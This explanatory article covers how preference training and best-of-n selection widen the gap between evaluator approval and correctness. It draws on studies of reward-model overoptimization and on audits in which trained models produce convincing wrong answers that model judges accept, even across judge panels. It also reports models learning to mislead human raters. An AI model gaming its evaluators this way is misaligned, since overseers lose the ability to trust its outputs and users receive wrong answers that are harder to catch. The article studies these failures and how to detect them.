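# Measuring the gap between how good AI outputs look to evaluators and how good they are after training

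## What is the gap between approval and correctness, and how is it calculated?

Developers train AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, partly on judgments of quality. People, or other models standing in for them, evaluate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they favour more common. But an evaluator who has three minutes to read an answer may accept a wrong one or reject a right one. Researchers who study this problem measure both correctness and approval on the same set of answers. *Correctness* is the share of answers that are right by the best available standard of truth, and *approval* is the share that an evaluator accepts as right. The gap is approval minus correctness, so if evaluators accept 75 answers out of 100 and only 50 are right, the gap is 25 percentage points.

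Researchers measure the gap between approval and correctness because training on approval may widen it. A model can get better at producing answers that evaluators approve without getting better at the task.

### How approval enters training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of web text. The result, called a base model, is more likely to continue a prompt than to answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, compares two models' replies to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with senators, lists of events and stray search text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.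 Both replies contain the correct name, and the further training mostly changed the form of the reply.

That further training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. Good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone there is no single answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

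Preference training starts from such comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use the picks to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

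P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a rater is equally likely to pick either output. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring output, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' picks as well as possible.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so the scale has no point at which an answer becomes correct. The comparisons don't contain that information either because, as Lambert notes, the answer a rater picks need only be better than its rival, and both can be wrong. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on several models' answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater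 preferred GPT-4's reply, which was correct but also longer and more careful-sounding, and we can't tell from this one choice which of these qualities the rater preferred it for.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 whose recipe became the standard one, used about 10,000 examples for imitation, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually charge the model for moving away from its starting point. They maximize

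average score − τ × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have shifted, and τ sets the price of shifting. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the model may drift into exploiting weaknesses of the reward model. Some methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but the raters' picks still set the direction.

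Developers no longer train models on approval alone. Lambert describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code, and the result determines the reward. This rewards correctness directly, but only on tasks where someone can write such a check. For much of the remaining work, developers still depend on approval, often from a model judge, which is a language model that receives instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. A judge is reference-free if it isn't given the correct answer.

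Selection can apply the same pressure without training. In best-of-n sampling, the model draws n answers to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and only the top-scoring answer is kept. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier theoretical work which found that best-of-n is equivalent in the limit to reinforcement learning under a KL constraint, and proved that a large n leads to reward hacking, meaning high scores without real improvement. Experimenters like the method because it avoids a training run. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses it alongside training to test model judges against an answer key that the judges never see.

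### Truth, verdict and score

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from before and after RLHF. They distinguish three quantities for each answer in such an experiment. The truth is whether the answer is right. The verdict is whether the evaluator, typically a person with limited time, accepts it as right. The score is what the training algorithm maximizes, typically the output of a reward model, because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much.

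The gap between approval and correctness compares the evaluator's verdict with the truth and leaves out the training score. An output can get a high training score even though evaluators can correctly reject it. In an older case that Wen and colleagues cite, developers trained a summarizer to maximize ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with reference summaries, and got barely readable text that any reader could reject. The gap covers a different failure, in which evaluators miss the errors and ratings rise. If one model judge supplies both the training score and the verdict, the two are the same, and the gap measures how far that judge's acceptances depart from the truth.

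Experiments can't observe the truth directly, so each one uses a substitute. A gold reward model is a reward model whose scores the experimenters treat as the truth. They train a second model to imitate it, optimize against the imitation, and see what happens to the gold score. An answer key is a set of reference answers, or of tests for a program, against which experimenters check each output. The substitute can also be the judgment of evaluators with more time or knowledge than the ordinary raters. These categories can overlap. For example, the answer key of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension set that Wen and colleagues used, comes from three to five people per question who worked without a time limit. A gold reward model gives scores on a sliding scale, so experiments that use one usually compare average scores rather than shares of right answers.

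### Deriving the gap from two kinds of mistake

When each answer is either right or wrong and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it, the evaluator can make two kinds of mistake. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. The *evaluation error rate* is the share of all answers that the evaluator misjudges.

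Accepted answers are either right ones that the evaluator recognized or wrong ones that slipped through. Hence

approval = correctness × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − correctness) × false-positive rate

and subtracting correctness from both sides leaves

gap = (1 − correctness) × false-positive rate − correctness × false-negative rate

Zhou states this identity for model judges, but *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the underlying relation to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The first product is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. The gap is the difference between these shares and the evaluation error rate is their sum, so the gap can't be larger than the error rate. Zhou points out that it also can't be larger than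 the share of wrong answers. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, the gap can't exceed 10 points, even if the evaluator accepts every wrong answer.

Here is an invented case with 200 answers from a model before preference training and 200 after it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 80 | 85 |
| Right but rejected | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong but accepted | 40 | 65 |
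| Wrong and rejected | 60 | 35 |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Approval | 60% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 65% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 15% |
| Gap | 10 points | 25 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 30% | 40% |

The identity gives a gap of 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 before training and 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.25 after. Adding the products instead of subtracting them gives the evaluator error rates of 30% and 40%. A developer who looked only at approval would see a 15-point gain, although the model is right exactly as often as before.

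Of the extra 15 points in the gap, 12.5 come from wrong answers that the raters now approve. The other 2.5 come from right answers that they used to reject and now approve, so on those answers the raters have improved.

Best-of-n produces a similar pattern from the "before" column without changing the model or the raters. For simplicity, this example assumes that every question is equally hard and every draw is independent. Best-of-4 draws four answers and keeps one that the raters accept, if there is one. The raters reject all four with probability 0.4⁴, about 2.6%, so approval rises from 60% to 97.4%. Correctness rises only to 65.6%, because a third of the answers these raters accept are wrong. The gap grows from 10 points to 31.8, and the false-positive rate among the selected answers rises from 40% to 94%. The raters judge each answer as they did before, but the wrong answers that remain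 after selection are mostly ones they accept. The false-positive rate therefore depends on both the evaluator and the set of answers, so a rise in it doesn't by itself mean that the evaluator has become careless.

### Why the gap is not enough on its own

Suppose that half the answers are right, and that the evaluator accepts 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 40% of the right ones. Approval and correctness are then both 50%, so the gap is zero, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The evaluator is still wrong about 40% of the answers, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

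For any fixed pair of error rates, the judge's pass rate matches the model's true correctness when that correctness equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the two rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. By the identity, that judge's pass rate is accurate for a model that is right 75% of the time, too high for weaker models, and too low for stronger ones.

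A change in correctness also changes the gap, even if the raters' error rates stay the same. More right answers leave fewer wrong ones to accept and more right ones to reject, so each added point of correctness lowers the gap by the sum of the two error rates. For the raters in the "before" column, that is 0.6 of a point. If correctness rises from 50% to 60%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.

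The gap can even shrink while wrong answers become more convincing. If training raises correctness from 50% to 75% and the raters end up with the error rates in the "after" column, the gap falls from 10 points to 5, and the evaluation error rate falls from 30% to 27.5%. Yet the raters now approve 65% of wrong answers, up from 40%. Neither the gap nor the evaluation error rate shows this increase, and a user who receives a wrong answer will find it harder to catch.

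A study therefore has to report the false-positive and false-negative rates alongside the gap, both before and after training. The identity is exact only if every figure comes from the same answers. Wen and colleagues, for instance, compute the false-positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which makes the before-and-after comparison fairer but means their published rates will not reproduce the gap exactly.

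Measuring the rates once and reusing them is risky, as the correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed makes plain. It solves the identity for correctness:

correctness = (approval − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that researchers routinely use uncorrected judge scores as estimates of model quality. It also warns against using one set of measured error rates for different models, which can badly distort the corrected figure when the denominator is small. In the invented case, the rates from before training give the correct figure for the untrained model, (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 50%. Applied to the trained model's approval of 75%, the same rates give 87.5%, a false improvement of 37.5 points. The rates from after training give (0.75 − 0.65) / 0.20 = 50%, the same as before training.

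## What do experiments show when a reward model stands in for the truth?

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so many experiments use a large reward model's scores to measure how good an answer is. This design is based on an earlier study in which people checked the answers.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to summarize Reddit posts, using RLHF with comparisons from paid labelers. A moderate amount of this training worked. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

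To test how far they could push the method, the team also optimized a series of summarizers against one fixed reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. They then asked labelers to compare the results with the original authors' summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

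This is *overoptimization*, pushing up a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving or falls. It also happened with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. When the team drew up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the best ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected with a reward model. Each point on such a curve requires a new round of human comparisons, and the training comparisons alone had taken thousands of labeler hours. Anyone who wants to vary the reward model, the data and the strength of optimization separately needs a judge that requires less human labor.

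### Replacing people with a gold model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one behind InstructGPT. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model, already trained to imitate good answers, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the experimenters always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing.

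They then optimized the answering model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the average proxy and gold-model scores throughout. The gold score played no part in the optimization. They shifted both scales so that the starting model averaged zero, and set one unit of gold score equal to one standard deviation.

The two scores typically rose together at first, but then the gold score flattened and fell while the proxy score kept rising. If we treat the proxy as the evaluator and the gold model as the truth, the difference between their scores represents the gap between approval and correctness.

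### Measuring how hard the proxy was optimized

To draw these curves, the experimenters need a horizontal axis, some measure of how much optimization has taken place. They use the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model:

KL = average of log(new probability of an answer / old probability), taken over the new model's answers

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If every answer the new model gives is twice as likely as it was before, the KL divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues plot their results against its square root, d = √KL, which behaves more like an ordinary distance.

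For best-of-n nobody has to estimate this number. Rank all the answers the model might give to a prompt by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n draws makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers that win gives, if no two answers tie,

KL of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1)/n

So KL grows very slowly with the number of draws. Best-of-4 costs 0.64 nats, best-of-1,000 about 5.9 and best-of-60,000 about 10.

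Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains erode. Both depend on the proxy and have to be fitted to data.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative values, not fitted ones, the best-of-n score is d − 0.2d². Its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats or, by the KL formula for best-of-n, about 1,400 draws.

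| Answers drawn (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Beyond 1,400 draws, the winning answer's proxy score keeps rising, because a larger pool can only raise the maximum, but its average gold score slowly falls. At 60,000 draws the gold score is still 93% of its peak, and it wouldn't fall back to its starting level until d = 5, which takes around 200 billion draws. Ten draws give 72% of the best possible gain in gold score.

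The two scores diverge well before the peak. Suppose the proxy's score rises in a straight line with slope α. The experiments found roughly this, although a straight line fitted the proxy scores poorly in detail. At the peak, d = 2.5, the proxy's score has risen by 2.5 and the gold model's by 1.25, so even someone who stopped exactly there would get half the improvement that the proxy shows.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The illustrative coefficients don't carry over to this curve, because they would put the peak at a KL divergence of nearly 3,000 nats. The curve also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The best-of-n curve is better supported. They chose its form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well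 when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

KL is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL to reach the same gold score, since each step moves the model further from where the previous step left it. The methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human labelers, who judged summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model.

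### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain a fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then favors quality and lucky noise equally, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, however strong the selection.

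For a reversal, the proxy has to err systematically on the kind of answers that optimization produces. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the rule no longer holds at those lengths. They attribute most of the β term to failures of this kind, and part of the shortfall in α to noise. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they didn't test it by looking for features that the proxies overvalued.

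The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues more broadly that optimization pushes a model to exploit whatever differences in quality its evaluator fails to detect. On this account, padding answers, agreeing with the user and making up reasoning are complementary ways of raising a score.

### What changes the curve

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score peaked higher with larger proxies because β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak for a proxy of a given size.

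Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the final gold score, while training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the answering model mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If more capable models exploited a proxy faster, the larger one should have peaked sooner. But two sizes are too few to settle the question, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models capable enough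 to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They judged that their own models were not that capable.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, a standard safeguard against overoptimization, acted like stopping training early in their runs. At any given KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. They add that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

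Collecting fresh labels during training might help more. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each one, the reinforcement-learning formula implies an extra gold score of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues didn't run this experiment.

### Several proxies, and noisy labels

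Unlike human labelers, the gold model in the 2022 experiment was always consistent. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with public models and added wrong labels. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the answering model had 1.4 billion. They trained the proxies on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped. They chose that rate because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time.

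As a possible remedy, they also trained five proxies on the same data from different random starting points. An answer that exploits a quirk of one proxy may not score highly on the other four. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the plain average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws and 44-million-parameter proxies, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among the proxies led to no overoptimization, even with noisy labels. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels, since one proxy's very high score can still pull up the average. Compared with a single proxy, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

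Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The two cautious ensembles reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, which didn't noticeably reduce performance. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final gold score.

How far this carries over to human raters depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and random flips tend to cancel out as the data grow. A rater who regularly overrates answers that sound confident makes errors in the same direction each time. Five proxies trained on that rater's labels will probably all score confidence highly, and because they agree, neither cautious method will penalize it.

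### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization even in direct preference optimization and related methods, which have no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they tested three such methods on models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods consistently overoptimized as the allowed KL divergence increased. The researchers lacked the computing power to try larger models.

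*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes it as common for performance under these methods to rise with distance from the starting model and then fall. This happens because direct preference optimization still uses a reward. It treats the change in the model's own probabilities as an implicit reward, fitted to the same limited set of comparisons. A developer can therefore optimize too hard against that reward even without a separate reward network.

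### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiment showed that more comparisons help but produced no clean formula for how much. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias argue that the achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

The argument starts from a simple picture. Suppose the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random draws then lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average when n is large. A divergence of K nats allows, roughly, a choice among e^K candidates, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer has learned nothing about any other, so the gain can't be larger than picking the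 best of those 2M would allow. The two limits together give

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt at hand. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a developer can come within a constant factor of this ceiling, even when the labels are noisy.

In practice, the divergence K should therefore grow like the logarithm of the amount of data. With less divergence, the developer misses achievable gains, and with more, the proxy provides no further useful information and its errors dominate. The returns to labelling are also very poor. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, so on the formula alone, 500 times as much data yields about 40% more gain. Doubling the gain available from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons.

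To test the dependence on M, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each one select from n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

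For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak across ten amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. This is strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the formula's square root, because plain log M accounted for 99.0% in the same setting and fit slightly better than the formula when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, however, the formula fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin.

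Some of the idealizations matter when applying the formula. The experimenters found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer with only a proxy can't do. They didn't estimate p, so the formula gives the rate at which a KL budget should grow but not the budget itself. They also didn't train an answering model, and instead reweighted the 8,192 answers they had already collected as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. They leave real training and human preferences to future work.

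### What a gold model can and cannot establish

The main advantage of this design is that it can score far more answers than people could. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both proxy and gold models in about 700 hours of computing on a single data-centre chip. A person who spent one minute on each of those 12.5 million answers would need about a century of full-time work. Because the gold model always gives the same answer the same score, experimenters can also change one part of the experiment and measure the whole curve again. Several teams using different models have found curves of much the same shape.

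They have found it for a particular quantity, however. On a common scale,

proxy score − truth = (proxy score − gold score) + (gold score − truth)

and these experiments measure only the first bracket. In a developer's training run, the gold model's place belongs to the human raters, so the second bracket is the difference between what raters approve and what is correct. A proxy that copied its raters perfectly would bring the first bracket to zero. Training could still teach the model to write wrong answers that those raters accept, and a gold-model experiment would record that as a complete success.

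Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They point out that labelers can choose options that only appear to be what they want. In an earlier experiment, for example, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

A gold model also makes mistakes. One of the examples that Gao and colleagues print is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 draws, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which is correct, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 draws, the top answer was about a tornado, and its gold score was −0.34, so here the gold score revealed the proxy's error. Among 30,000 draws, the top answer was about a pothole that damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, so the experiment counts it as a better answer than the sponge. A single riddle doesn't establish an error rate, but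 averages over many prompts can hide errors of this kind.

The summarization study provides more systematic evidence about a reward model of similar size. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made a summary shorter, it did so only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures), while other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time. The model also scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about 42% of cases. A gold model with this bias towards length would score padded outputs as better.

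The proxy and gold model may also share errors. The proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, so it picks up the gold model's biases, and Gao and colleagues built both models on the same GPT-3 architecture. They warn that their results may not carry over to human raters because of similarities between reward models. When both models overrate the same feature, optimization raises both scores and the experiment understates the damage. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the gold model and the proxies, which should reduce shared errors, but they still trained the proxies on the gold model's labels.

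Errors in the gold model could also exaggerate the damage. Heavily optimized answers differ from the text reward models usually learn from, so the gold score might fall partly because the gold model scores unfamiliar text inaccurately. The human check from 2020 is the best evidence against this, because people read the over-optimized summaries and liked them less.

Checking against human preference has a weakness too, because human preference may be a less reliable standard for the outputs that training produces. When Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, the labelers agreed with one another about 71% of the time. For two summaries by the model trained on human feedback, they agreed about 60% of the time, with a standard error of 6 points. The reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 70% to 62%. Perhaps the trained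 model's summaries were more alike, which would make it harder to choose between them.

Finally, an average gold score can fall because a few answers became terrible or because many became slightly worse. The average also doesn't distinguish wrong answers that an evaluator accepts from right answers that the evaluator rejects. To measure a false-positive rate, experimenters need questions with known answers, like the riddle, where "a sponge" is right whatever score a reward model gives it.

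## What happens when a model judge rewards answers whose correctness it cannot see?

An answer key can reveal errors that a gold reward model misses, provided the key isn't used in training. In a hidden-answer audit, a model judge receives a question and an answer, and its verdict is the only reward. Neither the judge nor the model being trained has access to the key. The experimenters then score the same answers against the key to compare the judge's approval with correctness. Most of these audits use mathematics or code, because a program can compare final numbers or run tests. Developers could train on such tasks without a judge by using the key for the reward, but the tasks can stand in for ones that have no key.

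### Approval rises while accuracy stays flat

Zhou ran this audit with Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each of two rounds, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then graded them. Zhou instructed it to solve each problem independently and score the final answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as acceptance. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and used direct preference optimization to make answers like the accepted ones more likely.

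For the 4-billion-parameter model, tested on 1,319 new questions and averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% before training to 93.8% after, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy grew from 51 points to about 74, so roughly two-thirds of the final gap came from the judge being lenient from the start.

Nearly all of the growth came from wrong answers. In the run for which Zhou gives detailed error rates, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while the share of right answers it accepted stayed at about 96%. These figures imply that about 28% of accepted answers were right before training and about 21% afterwards, when an accepted answer was hardly more likely to be right than one picked at random.

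The judge was also the model being trained, so its standards might have slipped. To check, Zhou had the untrained model grade answers from before and after training on 128 questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion model and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion model. Since this judge hadn't changed, the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers accepted after training were neatly laid out and contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than those accepted before, so added length doesn't explain the increase.

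Zhou also ran a true-reward control, which used the same algorithm and questions but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap moved by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by 3 points. In the matching runs with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdict, not from preference optimization alone. However, the 3-point gain is small, so the control is weak evidence of how much the model could have learned from a better reward.

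The effect doesn't appear in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed near 24%. The false-positive rate in those three runs rose from 54% to 75–82%. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly, by amounts that chance could explain. The five runs differed only in their random seed, so a single run could have shown either result.

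Selection without training produced a similar gap on programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and judged them without seeing the unit tests. With one program per problem, the gap was 20 points. When Zhou selected a program the judge preferred from each set of 16, the gap was 59 points (95% confidence interval 51 to 67). The share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

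### More judges did not close the gap

A developer could try to catch the errors with a judge from another company. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to several judges that were not used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
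| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge, including those from the Llama and Gemma families, accepted more wrong answers after training. Requiring judges from three families to agree still let through 55% of wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, 47% would have passed in this run. The 55% is barely below the 57% that the Llama judge accepted alone, so the other two judges rejected almost none of the wrong answers it accepted.

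Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and training raises plausibility. Under that assumption, Zhou proves that no voting rule in which an extra acceptance can never turn a pass into a fail will help, because every judge is more likely to accept wrong answers that look more plausible. The judges' acceptances of wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, which fits a shared signal but leaves plenty of room for other influences.

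Rewarding the model for satisfying all three judges raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge that had no role in the reward accepted 85%, up from 56%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found it much more effective to make the judge commit to an answer before comparing it with the model's. With an ordinary instruction to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, the false-positive rate was still 71.9%. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer, and could accept only a match. Both figures come from the same Qwen3-4B judge on 128 questions, and the judge could see the model's answer in both cases.

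The reason is that a judge which solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it happens to make the same mistake. Hence

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Here the judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so if it had recomputed the answers independently, it should have accepted at most about 7% of wrong ones. It accepted 71.9%, about ten times that, so it can't have been recomputing independently, whatever its instructions. Zhou concludes that the displayed answer anchored it. Hiding the answer entirely worked about as well, with the judge accepting roughly 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones on the full test set.

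When used as a training reward, the version with the answer hidden kept the false-positive rate at zero across about 380 wrong answers in three runs. This prevented the gap from growing, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat in these runs too.

Making a judge commit to its own solution before grading fails as a check when the judge can't do the task. On the programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B's own solutions were mostly wrong, and the check raised its best-of-16 gap from 59 points to 64. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap fell from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. A judge that shares the trained model's misconceptions will also tend to repeat its mistakes, and essays have no final answer to compare with the judge's own.

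In the Gemma experiment, it is less certain how much of the improvement comes from commitment alone. The judge that solved problems itself had its reasoning mode switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), while the ordinary judge could write only 256, so the extra room to think may also have helped.

### How much depends on low accuracy

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low in the main experiment (20%) by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a fixed answer format, so that there would be many wrong answers for the judge to accept. With reasoning allowed, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 84% of a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 9 points, in a single run. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model was truthful 89% of the time, and the judge's acceptance rate was 4 points lower than the share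 of answers that were right.

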